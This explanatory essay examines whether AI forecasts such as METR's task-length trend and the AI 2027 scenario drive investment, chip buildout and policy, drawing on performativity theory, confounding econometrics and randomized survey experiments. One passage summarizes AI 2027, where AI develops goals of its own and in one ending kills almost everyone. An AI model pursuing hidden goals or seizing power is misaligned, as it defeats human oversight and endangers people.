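# Do AI Forecasts Drive Investment, Compute Buildout and Policy? The Evidence

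## The claim that AI forecasts help cause what they predict

AI forecasts are published estimates of what artificial intelligence will be able to do, and by when. Forecasters poll experts, extend measured trends, run prediction markets (in which people bet on outcomes) and write dated stories of how the technology might develop. Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Forecasts of when AI will reach AGI or a similar level are called timelines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), found that expert timelines had shifted over five years from mid-century toward the near term, and that prediction markets and models based on computing trends now center on the 2030s.

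Critics say that AI forecasts draw money, chips and political attention to AI, and that this helps the forecasts come true. This is hard to test because forecasts tend to change when AI changes. A company that expands its data center plans after a striking forecast may be reacting to the forecast or to the new model that prompted it.

One chart illustrates the supposed chain. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people, timed expert programmers on a set of software tasks and then gave AI agents the same tasks. For each model, it estimated the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model could complete with a success rate of about 50%. That length was doubling roughly every seven months. METR published the result in March 2025, and in January 2026 it appeared in *2026*, an essay for company founders from Sequoia, one of the best-known venture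 capital firms. The essay called the trend the "one exponential curve to bet on" and said current agents could work reliably for about 30 minutes. At METR's rate, that would grow to eight hours after four doublings, or 28 months, so the essay predicted that agents would do a full day's expert work by 2028, a year's by 2034 and a century's by 2037.

According to the critics, investors fund AI companies because they believe the curve, and the companies then buy chips to train the models that supply the curve's next points. In *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a New York Times story republished by The Star, Kevin Roose wrote that hundreds of billions of dollars had gone into data centers and chips "in hopes of continuing the chart's upward trajectory". He did not name any purchase that someone had made because of the chart.

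### Who makes the claim

Sociologists made the general argument long before anyone applied it to METR. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, asked their colleagues to turn from "looking into the future to looking at the future", meaning that they should study how people use claims about the future to raise resources and coordinate work in the present. They drew on Harro van Lente, who argued that a technological promise can "mobilise attention, guide efforts and legitimate actions". Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) introduced the approach in a journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars founded in 2002, called expectations "fundamentally decisive" for the fortunes of technologies.

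The field's own evidence shows that "decisive" is too strong. Brown and Michael studied xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissue in human patients, and warned that "the past is littered with failed futures". A promise can raise a great deal of money for something that never works. Van Lente pointed out in *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* that formal forecasts circulate among many informal ones. An investor who quotes METR has also heard founders' pitches and rivals' plans, and would have had views about AI without METR's chart.

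*Measuring is not enough anymore*, a 2026 forum post, makes the claim about AI most bluntly. Its writer contributed a task to METR's test suite and now regrets some of that work because, in the writer's view, it is "both predicting and causing the steady increase of AI capabilities". The post compares METR's curve to Moore's law, the observed doubling of components on a chip, which Gordon Moore came to describe as a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy. To argue that the curve also causes progress, the writer relies on Sequoia's essay and on a supposition that venture capitalists copy one another, so more funding has probably followed Sequoia's lead.

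A commenter under the post correctly objected that METR published the chart on March 19, 2025, so it cannot have influenced the earlier models whose scores made up the original trend line. The commenter also argued that scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used in training, do not depend on anybody's will. That may be true, but somebody has to decide to pay for the computing power, and a forecast could influence that decision.

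*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that talk of AGI produces self-sustaining stories that "justify continued investment" and steer policy, "often without delivering tangible progress". This conflicts with the METR critic's claim that forecasts speed up progress, since it implies that they mostly produce more hype. The deep-hype account fits the record badly, because METR's task lengths were doubling every three to four months by April 2026, though that does not show that forecasts contributed to the speedup.

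### *AI 2027* and its authors' answer

The forecast most often accused of helping to cause what it predicts is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story published on April 3, 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds the world's largest data centers and uses AI to speed up its own research. In early 2027 OpenBrain's systems come close to automating programming, and China steals the leading model. Later that year, after warning signs that the AI has goals of its own, a committee of government and company officials votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the company does not slow down. By December it has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every cognitive task, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, a pause of a few months, with a good deal of luck, is enough to prevent this.

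*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who now works at the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that produced the scenario. *AI 2027* anticipated the accusation, saying that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its goal is "predictive accuracy". A footnote, which a commenter reproduces in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, acknowledges that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling effect, but says "We emphatically are not doing this".

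They did want to influence readers, though. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said on the AI risk podcast AXRP (*50*, 2026) that a scenario reaches a wide audience and feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. The attention *AI 2027* received was at about the 90th percentile of what Lifland had expected, and more readers focused on the year 2027 than the team had anticipated. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds of AGI, were later. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 at publication and has since moved to about 2030. Any influence *AI 2027* had on its readers therefore came partly through a date earlier than its authors' central estimates.

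Saffron Huang, who works on the social effects of AI, called the search for accurate predictions "highly counterproductive for good outcomes" in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a conversation with Jessica Dai. She argued that a smooth story by people with forecasting credentials makes one future look inevitable and hides the points at which people could change it. In venture capital, she said, investors fund something because of the hype around it, and the money then lets it win its market.

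Daniel Kokotajlo partly accepts the claim. He told the journalist Jasmine Sun, in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, that he worries about AI companies putting *AI 2027* in their investor pitch decks, raising more money and going faster. But he thinks they would otherwise find another justification for what they already want to do, so the scenario makes little difference to their fundraising or behavior. He also thinks silence would be worse, and said it would be silly to tell people that the bus is heading off a cliff but that they must not talk about it in case the driver accelerates.

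His first reply is a claim about what would have happened without the scenario, and he gave no evidence for it. Huang also gave no evidence for her view that he probably underrates his influence. It is coherent to expect a text to rouse the public without moving companies, because executives at AI companies had been thinking about AGI for years and most of the public had not.

The group now recommends policy as well as making forecasts. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group's new essay recommends an international deal to delay superintelligence until 2040. If governments act on that essay, they will be following a proposal rather than acting on a forecast.

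### Self-fulfilling prophecy and performativity

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. In his example, a rumor that a sound bank will fail leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. Under Merton's definition, the belief must start out false, and the behavior it provokes must make it true. People who apply the phrase to AI often forget the first condition. If AI would have reached some level in 2030 anyway, a forecast of 2030 was simply right, however many investors read it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks behind METR's chart are contrived and that the sample of human testers is tiny and biased. If that is so, and the chart overstated progress but attracted the investment that then brought AI up to the level it showed, it would be a textbook case of what Merton meant. A self-defeating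 forecast has the opposite effect, as when a warning of a shortage leads people to prevent it. One formal model, in which the outcome depends partly on the forecast, covers both kinds.

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist of finance, used the broader idea of performativity, in which a statement or model changes what it describes because people believe or use it. The word goes back to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed that a person who says "I apologize" is doing something rather than reporting it. MacKenzie's main case was the Black–Scholes formula for pricing options, which are contracts giving the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. He distinguished several grades of performativity, three of which New England Diary describes.

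In the weakest grade, generic performativity, people use the model as a tool. Sequoia's essay meets that test. In effective performativity, using the model has an effect. In what MacKenzie called Barnesian performativity, after the sociologist Barry Barnes, that effect is to make the world more like the model. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* defines the opposite, counterperformativity, as a case where using a model actively undermines its postulates. MacKenzie found both in the options market. Traders in Chicago in the 1970s carried sheets of prices calculated from the formula, and actual prices drew closer to it. He argued that a hedging technique built on the same theory then helped worsen the crash of October 1987, after which prices fit the formula less well.

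METR's curve shows why the effective and Barnesian grades need separating. If the chart had brought in just enough money to keep task lengths doubling every seven months, its effect would have been Barnesian. Progress instead ran ahead of the line. The chart may have caused some of that acceleration. If so, it was effective but not Barnesian, because it made the seven-month trend less accurate.

The concept of performativity has critics. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, pointed out that any social practice is bound to involve some performativity, and that this kind "is not very interesting". *Pomo Periscope VI* (Organizations and Markets, 2006) complained that the thesis cannot be proved wrong, since its supporters relabel every failed prediction as counterperformative. The complaint is fair when the word is used loosely. MacKenzie and Bamford's definition avoids this problem because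 it requires someone to show that use of the model produced the contrary result. If 2027 ends without superintelligence, that alone will not show that *AI 2027* helped to prevent it.

### Whose forecast, and how far its influence reaches

Influence probably also depends on who issues the forecast. METR is funded mainly by private philanthropy and accepts free computing credits, but no money, from the big AI companies. Its researchers say they are not rooting for any outcome. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, by contrast, had all predicted AGI within five years by the time *AI 2027* came out, and they need investors who find that believable. They also control budgets, so when one of them predicts rapid progress and then spends heavily to achieve it, the prediction may be little more than a statement of the company's plans.

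Banks and consultancies sell their estimates, many of them about spending and revenue, to clients who may be the ones investing. Grid planners are less free than those clients to ignore a forecast, because their procedures require them to plan power plants and lines directly from load forecasts, which are utilities' or grid operators' official estimates of future electricity demand.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict. Current forecasting sources overlap. *AI 2027* uses METR's trend in its extrapolations, its team works one floor away from METR, and Kokotajlo, one of its authors, came from OpenAI. Two forecasts that agree may therefore provide less than twice the information of one.

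"Forecasts drive AI" can mean at least five things, which form a ladder:

1. **The forecast is known.** The people who decide have come across it. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios, and appeared to refer to it in a May 2025 interview, as noted in Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.
2. **It is cited.** Someone invokes it in public or in a document, as Sequoia did with METR's trend.
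3. **It is used in a decision.** It enters the deliberation itself, for example as an input to a planning model or in the stated reasons for a rule.
4. **It changes the decision.** Had nobody published the forecast, and had the news about AI's abilities been the same, the decision would have been different. That difference is the forecast's influence.
5. **It changes AI progress.** The altered decision makes AI advance faster, more slowly or along another path.

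A forecast's influence can stop at any rung. A company may use a forecast to justify a purchase it had already decided on, as Kokotajlo expects of the pitch decks, in which case the influence stops at the third rung. It stops at the fourth if the forecast does persuade an investor, but that investor only displaces another or funds a data center that cannot get chips or power.

Most of the available evidence sits on the lower rungs, because reading and quoting a forecast leave public traces, while nobody records the decision they would have made without it. Roose's sentence about the hundreds of billions belongs on the fourth rung, as does the remark by Sarma and colleagues at RAND that computing-based models "increasingly shape expectations and investment in AI", but the evidence offered for such statements is mainly that people talk about the forecasts. Sarma and colleagues also observe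 that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because an official who knows that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance.

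## How to separate a forecast's influence from news about AI

Nobody can observe the decision that would have followed without a forecast, and the forecast's accuracy doesn't show how much influence it had. If forecasters predict a boom in data center spending and the boom arrives, the prediction may have helped to cause it, or the forecasters may have seen it coming. Economists explained in the 1950s why a correct forecast is compatible with both explanations.

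### Forecasts that feed into their own results

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that theory and statistics alone could never make economic forecasting work, because a forecast with enough authority and reach sets off economic activity that alters the outcome (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey, *Performative Prediction*). Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) by distinguishing private predictions, which influence nothing, from public ones. They concluded that a public prediction could change events and still come true. Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion that year about election forecasts, which may draw voters toward the leader or toward the underdog.

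A linear version of their argument needs one equation:

Y = a + bF

Here Y is spending, F is the published forecast, a is what companies would spend without it, and b is the extra spending that each forecast dollar brings. The forecast confirms itself when Y equals F, which happens at

F* = a/(1 − b)

Suppose companies would spend $100 billion on data centers if no forecast were published, and each dollar in a published forecast adds 20 cents to that spending. A forecaster who correctly estimates the $100 billion and publishes it will see companies spend $120 billion, and will look too cautious. A forecaster who publishes $125 billion will look exactly right, although the forecast itself caused $25 billion of the spending.

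A forecast's accuracy doesn't show whether it influenced spending, because an outsider sees the forecast and the result but not a or b. If both are $125 billion, companies may have ignored the forecast and always meant to spend that much (a = 125, b = 0), or they may have been going to spend only half as much without it (a = 62.5, b = 0.5). Similarly, spending of $120 billion after a forecast of $100 billion fits the influential forecast above, but it also fits a forecast that nobody read.

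The equation crudely treats the absence of a forecast as a forecast of zero, so even a gloomy forecast raises spending in the equation. But investors already have expectations, and a forecast probably influences them only to the extent that it differs from what they expected.

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that a published forecast can come true if the outcome stays within bounds and responds to the forecast without jumps, even if the response is not a straight line. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 1, any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal where forecast and outcome are equal. If the response jumps, the curve may never touch that diagonal. Suppose a government builds emergency power plants whenever the forecast shortage is 50 or more, so that the shortage is 20 after those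 forecasts and 60 after any lower one. Then no published forecast of the shortage can come true. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

Even where a self-confirming forecast exists, it is hard to calculate. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know every equation in the model, including how far people will believe the forecast. The paper's own model divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a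 public prediction can come true even where no correct private prediction was possible. Critics of AI forecasts tend to picture technology companies as trackers, each building because it expects its rivals to build. The same forecast would lead a hermit company to build less, because it would expect a glut.

### How an influential forecaster can look merely accurate

A forecaster can also reach the self-confirming number by trial and error. In the example, starting from 100 and publishing each year's result as the next year's forecast gives 120, then 124, then 124.8. Each round cuts the remaining error to a fifth of its previous size. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) proved a general version for machine-learning models in *Performative Prediction*. In their running example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges the customer more interest, which makes default more likely.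 They call a model performatively stable if it is the best available fit to the data its own use produces. They showed that repeated retraining leads to such a model when the world's response to it is weak enough and the measure of error is well behaved. In another of their examples, a coin's bias depends partly on the prediction, and the stable value is μ/(1 − ε), the same form as a/(1 − b).

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed that efficient procedures can always find predictions that match outcomes on average, even when the predictions influence those outcomes. The match holds within any groups of cases an auditor chooses in advance. The forecaster never has to learn that the forecasts have an influence, and someone who looked only at the data could conclude that they have none and that the forecaster is "just a great predictor".

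He also showed that such predictions can be nearly useless. Imagine that a start-up's chance of success always equals whatever probability a famous forecaster publishes, because funders follow it. If the forecaster gives every start-up 50 percent, half of them succeed. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated but don't help anyone tell which start-ups will succeed. Publishing 99 percent for every start-up would be just as well calibrated and far more accurate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe how a forecaster can predict well either by learning how the world is or by changing it so that the prediction holds.

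When b is negative, a higher forecast of Y lowers Y. Suppose Y is a chip shortage that would reach 100 units without a warning, and manufacturers reduce it by a quarter of a unit for every unit forecast. A forecast of 100 then leads to a shortage of 75, and only a forecast of 80 comes true. The forecaster who warned of 100 looks alarmist, and manufacturers may ignore the next warning, even though the first one reduced the shortage.

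A forecast can also be self-fulfilling at first and self-defeating later. If a prominent investor predicts that data centers will earn poor returns, lenders lend less and the shares of data center companies fall, which seems to confirm the prediction. Developers then build only their best projects, which may earn good returns. Measurements of the forecast's influence taken after a week and after five years could therefore point in opposite directions.

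### When the same news moves the forecast and the money

Even with many years of data, it would be hard to estimate b for AI by checking whether spending rises when forecasts do, because capability news (new information about what AI systems can do or cost) affects both forecasts and investment. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder.

Write investment as I, the forecast as F and capability news as K:

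I = gF + dK + error

F = rK + noise

The number g is the forecast's influence and d is the direct effect of the news on investment. The number r says how strongly the forecast follows the news. An analyst who leaves out K, and simply fits a line relating investment to forecasts, will on average get the slope

g + d × Cov(F,K)/Var(F)

The covariance, Cov(F,K), measures how much the forecast and the news move together, and the variance, Var(F), measures how much the forecast moves overall. Suppose F and K each have variance 1, their correlation r is 0.9, the effect of the news d is 1, and the true influence of the forecast g is 0.1. The covariance is then 0.9, and the analyst's estimate is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0, ten times the true influence. If the forecast had no influence, the analyst would still get 0.9, which is hard to distinguish from 1.0 with ordinary amounts of data.

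The textbook remedy is to include K in the regression. This works if the measure of capability news is perfect, although it leaves only 19 percent of the forecast's variation for estimating its influence. But nobody has a perfect measure, and benchmark scores miss much of what a company learns from trying a model on its own work or from seeing an unreleased one. Suppose the analyst's measure equals K plus random error with a quarter of K's variance, which would be good by the standards of social science. The estimated influence then falls only from 1.0 to about 0.61, still about six times the true value.

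Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) proved in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that when a prediction is a fixed function of the same facts that affect the outcome, no amount of data generated this way can in general separate the prediction's effect from the effect of those facts. A trend line that anyone could redraw from public test scores comes close to this case.

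They also found three conditions under which the two effects can be told apart. The prediction may contain randomness. It may depend on the facts in a more complicated way than the outcome does. Or it may come in steps, such as "high risk" and "low risk", so that two nearly identical cases on either side of a cutoff receive different predictions. In simulations built on census income data, they tested whether a model that took earlier predictions as an input could anticipate outcomes under a new predictor. When none of the three conditions held, adding the predictions made the model perform worse, but any one condition was enough to avoid this. For AI, steps are perhaps the most useful of the three. Evidence accumulates gradually, but a forecaster's headline date may jump by a year, and a jump in spending at the same moment would be hard to attribute to the evidence.

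### Plans, decoration and real information

Like capability news, reverse causation can make a forecast look influential, because companies' spending plans may have shaped the forecast. Many AI forecasts start from the computing power that companies are likely to have, which forecasters estimate partly from the companies' own plans. For example, a company might decide in January to build a data center, a forecaster might learn of its chip orders and shorten a timeline in June, and the construction spending might appear in the accounts the following year. The data would show the forecast before the spending, even though the company made its decision before either. Timing evidence therefore needs the date of the decision, not the date of the payment.

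Citations can mislead too. An executive may quote a forecast to justify spending already decided on, as Daniel Kokotajlo expects AI companies to do in their pitch decks. The budget would be the same without the forecast. Counting citations can also miss influence, since an official who was swayed by a forecast they heard about from a colleague has no reason to cite it.

A forecast's influence is hardest to isolate when the forecast also contains new information. METR's chart of task lengths showed a trend, but it also reported measurements that nobody outside METR had. A company that invested after reading it may have been responding sensibly to those measurements, and it is unclear how much of its response to attribute to the forecast.

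Monetary policy offers a well-studied parallel. In standard models, the economy slows when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, unexpectedly raises interest rates. Nakamura and Steinsson (2013), in *High Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality*, measured these surprises by the change in futures prices in the 30 minutes around each scheduled announcement. They found that professional forecasters raised their growth predictions after a surprise increase. Their explanation, the "Fed information effect", is that people take the increase as a sign that the Fed thinks the economy is stronger than they had believed. By their estimate, about two-thirds of the response of real interest rates (rates adjusted for inflation) came from changed beliefs about the economy, and a third from tighter policy.

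They did not conclude that the announcements caused all the growth that forecasters then expected. Much of what the Fed revealed would have come out through other sources, so revealing it only had the effect of people learning it earlier. The same reasoning applies to AI forecasts. If METR's chart led a fund to make an investment in March that the next two model releases would have led it to make in September, the chart moved the investment forward by six months, and a critic who credits the chart with the whole sum overstates its influence.

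Economists now dispute the information effect because public news may confound it. Bauer and Swanson (2023), in *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"*, reproduced the central finding that a surprise increase of one percentage point was associated with a 0.92-point rise in forecast growth. Of the eight announcements that contributed most to this relationship, four came in months when the economy was plainly weakening, such as January 2008, and four when it was strengthening. The Fed and the forecasters had reacted to the same public news, including the monthly employment report. When Bauer and Swanson controlled for that news, the relationship turned negative, as standard models predict. They also surveyed the forecasters, and most said that they either did not revise their forecasts after Fed announcements or revised them in the conventional direction.

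In the original design, Nakamura and Steinsson measured interest rates over half an hour, but the survey of growth forecasts came out once a month, so each revision included weeks of other news. They acknowledged that this part of their analysis needed stronger assumptions. Investment in AI changes even more slowly, so a study gains little from dating a forecast to the minute if it then looks at a year of capital spending.

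### Ways to break the link

Random assignment deals with the confounder most directly. If researchers randomly choose who sees a forecast, news about AI capabilities cannot explain why the people who saw it differ from those who did not. But large decisions are hard to randomize. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation prevents lenders from setting interest rates at random to learn their effect, and a technology company is unlikely to decide at random whether to build a data center. Experiments therefore mostly measure beliefs or small choices.

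Narrow time windows can be used to study real decisions, at least when those decisions are trades. An event study compares prices around an event with the prices expected without it. Researchers can attribute a price movement to a forecast if nothing else important happened in the window. The method captures only the effect of the surprise, since prices already reflect what investors expected. It also provides little evidence about later consequences. The surprises Nakamura and Steinsson studied were typically about a twentieth of a percentage point, too small for them to directly estimate the effect on future output, which many other things influence.

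A scenario assembled from public evidence contains no new model or test result, so a reaction to it is more likely to be a reaction to the forecast itself than to news about AI. An information effect can still occur if readers think the forecaster has private information. Readers of *AI 2027* knew that Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and some may have inferred that he had seen evidence they had not.

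A forecast's influence and news about AI normally move investment in the same direction, but they should have opposite effects when a prominent forecaster moves a date later while models keep improving, as Kokotajlo did after publishing *AI 2027*. The later date should reduce investment, and the news of better models should increase it. If spending keeps rising, the forecast cannot have been the main cause, although it may have slowed the rise. This comparison requires checking why the forecaster changed the date, because a revision made when progress was slower than expected is itself a response to news.

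Dated drafts of a budget or bill can help show whether a forecast influenced its figures or was only cited to support them. If the figures were the same before and after the forecast came out, the forecast changed at most the wording. The case for influence is much stronger if a figure changed after the forecast came out and nothing else that could explain the change happened between the two drafts.

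Finally, when people decide by formula, as in the auctions where grid operators buy future generating capacity, an analyst can sometimes rerun the decision without the forecast. This gives the cleanest estimate available of a forecast's influence on a real decision. The analyst has to choose a realistic substitute for the forecast, because planners who lacked one estimate of demand would have used another. The forecast's influence is the difference between the actual result and the result with the substitute.

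### One link measured on Polymarket

*Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) shows how much work it can take to test a single step in the chain. Polymarket is a prediction market, where a contract trading at 62 cents implies a 62 percent chance that an event will happen. The researchers tested whether journalists are more likely to quote those odds after they move sharply. They identified 44,976 "dislocations" among 173.7 million trades in 2024 and 2025, defined as price moves of at least five percentage points with heavy one-sided trading. They also searched 6,990 news articles for sentences quoting market odds and traced 918 such sentences to a particular market.

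They compared weeks when a market had a dislocation with ordinary weeks for the same market. After a dislocation, relevant articles quoted the market's odds at a rate about 33 percent higher. The result held when they reshuffled the dislocation labels within the same topic and week, and when they compared markets that had moved with similar markets that had not. But the size of the move mattered much less than how prominent the market already was, and the press quoted the odds within seven days of only about 1.4 percent of dislocations.

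Ibrahim and Zaki call the link between price moves and press citations of the odds an association, because an outside event could have prompted both the trading and the coverage. Among first citations, 74 percent came after the price move, but that would also happen if traders react to news faster than reporters write about it. In the technology category, the one closest to AI, the association was positive in 2024 but negative in 2025. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that reporters cover product announcements directly and have little need to quote odds.

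Even if the association had been firmly causal, it would have linked only a price to a quotation, which is several steps short of a changed budget. The influence that reaches the end of such a chain is roughly the product of the fractions passed on at each step, so a strong first link can still lead to almost no effect on spending.

### Tracing a single decision

Statistical methods need many cases, but some of the most important AI decisions happened only once. For decisions like these, political scientists use process tracing, which tests a causal claim about a single decision against documents, dates and testimony about how people made it. Its value depends on researchers working out, before they look at the evidence, what they would expect to find if each explanation were true.

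If *AI 2027* changed an official's decision, the official or an adviser must have known its contents before the decision. Political scientists call a check for such necessary evidence a hoop test. It can rule out a claim but can't confirm it. The commenter who noted that METR's chart came out too late to have affected the earlier models on it was applying this test. Hoop tests need accurate dates, since a draft may circulate privately for months before publication.

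Other evidence, which the same literature calls a smoking gun, would be nearly decisive if found, although its absence proves little. An example would be an internal memo that raised a budget from one figure to another and gave a forecast as the reason, written when nobody expected outsiders to read it. A speech praising the forecast after the money was spent would not qualify, because a decision-maker who used the forecast only to justify a decision already made would give the same speech.

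An example with invented numbers shows how much the two kinds of evidence can differ in strength. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a forecast changed a decision. The decision-maker would certainly have read a forecast that changed the decision, and had a 60 percent chance of reading one that did not. Learning that they read it raises the 20 percent to only about 29 percent. Now suppose a revealing memo would surface in 20 percent of cases where the forecast changed the decision and in 1 percent of cases where it did not. Finding the memo raises the original 20 percent to about 83 percent, and failing to find it lowers it to about 17 percent.

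JD Vance's reading of *AI 2027* is weak evidence that the scenario affected White House policy. It meets one condition for influence, but many people who read the scenario changed nothing they were doing. For companies, the records that could show whether a forecast influenced a decision are mostly board papers and internal budgets, which outsiders seldom see unless a court or a legislature demands them. The lack of a known memo therefore counts only slightly against influence. But a firm date showing that a company committed the money before the forecast existed, even in draft, is enough to rule out influence on that decision.

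## Experiments that give people forecasts at random

When researchers choose at random who sees a forecast, exposure to it is uncorrelated with capability news. In the regression from the previous section, this makes Cov(F,K) zero and removes the term that made a small influence look ten times too large. People may still be responding to new facts that came with the forecast rather than to the prediction itself, so researchers can give everyone the same evidence and vary only the prediction.

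### Dates and warnings shown to the public

Political scientists Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University came close to that design in March 2024. They randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), three groups read that experts expected machine learning and robotics to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The forecast year was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group read no timeline.

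According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Reading about an early date only slightly changed participants' estimates of when their own and other people's jobs would be automated. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three timeline groups, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but the same policy preferences. Only the most distant date, 2060, significantly raised worry about losing a job, perhaps because readers found it more believable than a claim that the disruption was two years away.

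In this experiment, bringing the forecast date forward by 34 years had no visible effect on what people wanted the government to do, although critics of *AI 2027* worry that a near date creates urgency. The sample may have been too small to detect a small effect. With four equal groups of about 610 people each and a yes-or-no question that splits opinion evenly, two groups must differ by between five and six percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant. Participants also answered more than a year before *AI 2027* came out, and people who were unmoved by a near date then might react differently after another two years of using the technology.

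Changing the message had clearer effects than changing the date. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and showed some of them a statement about automation and AI by an invented politician. The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, the optimistic one predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and the balanced one called the future uncertain. In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Menon and Zhang's smaller groups could easily have missed effects of two to four points.

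Each of these statements also included a promise of a policy to match its prediction, such as protecting workers or promoting AI. Readers of the pessimistic version may have liked the promise rather than believed the forecast. The demand that version created was also vague. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution by similar amounts.

### Managers who watched a two-minute video

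In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) tested forecasts on about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain, recruited in November 2025. They assigned each manager to one of three short videos. One described the benefits of AI for productivity, including a Goldman Sachs prediction that it could raise global output by 7 percent over a decade and a McKinsey forecast of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year in economic benefits. Another covered job losses, including Goldman's estimate that AI could expose 300 million jobs to automation and the Ford chief executive's expectation that AI would replace over half of American white-collar jobs. The control video listed facts about AI companies.

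The productivity video had no significant average effect on whether managers intended to adopt AI or argue for it at work, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations. The job-loss video reduced both intentions by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two-thirds of the managers who watched it scored below the control group's average, compared with the half expected if the video had no effect. Their hiring intentions also fell by 0.2 standard deviations, so they were not planning to employ people instead of using AI.

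This fits poorly with the idea that bold forecasts create demand for AI. The trillion-dollar predictions influenced hardly anyone, and the prediction that AI could replace half the office staff made managers want less of it. If they also bought less, the second forecast would be partly self-defeating.

Some managers may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The job-loss video ended by warning that adopting AI "could displace certain roles within your team", and managers then answered questions about adopting AI. But the productivity video ended with an equally pointed appeal to adopt AI, and managers did not follow it, so a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain the whole effect. A harder problem is that both videos mixed forecasts with findings from completed studies, such as a 13 percent fall in employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed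 to AI. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the forecasts from the effect of the findings.

### What firms do when they learn about their rivals

Information about competitors seems to affect companies' plans more than predictions about the technology do. In *Innovation without borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues ran an experiment inside a European Central Bank survey in late 2025. They asked 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries what share of similar firms had invested in AI, then told a randomly chosen half the true figures. On average, firms had underestimated the share in their own country by 14 percentage points. Those that saw the figures planned to put 10.13 percent of their investment over the next twelve months into AI, compared with 8.33 percent in the control group, an increase of more than a fifth.

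The figures described the past, but they changed what firms expected their rivals to do next. Baumann and colleagues estimated that each additional percentage point in the expected share of domestic rivals investing in AI raised the share of its own budget that a firm planned to spend on AI by 0.57 points. Expectations about firms in the foreign comparison group, Germany, France and Italy, had no significant effect. The response to domestic rivals was stronger in less concentrated markets, which fits a fear of falling behind. These firms behaved like "trackers", building because they expected others to build. The 0.57 estimate can't be used as the b in the earlier equation Y = a + bF because the units don't match, since the expectation is a share of firms and the response is a share of a budget.

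A similar experiment in Italy makes the size of the AI response less certain. Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, told half of about 3,000 firms in a Bank of Italy survey their competitors' adoption rates. The share planning to adopt robots rose by 6.7 percentage points, but plans to adopt AI did not change significantly. The researchers could not rule out a modest effect on AI, and they suggested that many firms were already using it or still treated it as an experiment. They also asked whether a firm would adopt AI, so firms already using it could only answer yes, whereas such firms could say in the European survey that they would spend more.

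Only one of the AI studies followed firms long enough to see what they did. Menkhoff (2024), in *Firms' AI Adoption*, registered a plan to divide 6,000 German firms into three groups in June 2024. One would receive no information, one would read about recent studies of productivity gains from generative AI, and one would learn how common AI was in its industry. Menkhoff (2025), in *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, reported that both kinds of information raised beliefs about AI's potential. Among firms where the person who answered the survey had a lot of authority over decisions, those whose beliefs had risen were more likely to be using AI a year later. A forecast may change nothing if it persuades someone who can't approve a purchase. News about competitors' use of AI also led firms that already used AI to cut their prices.

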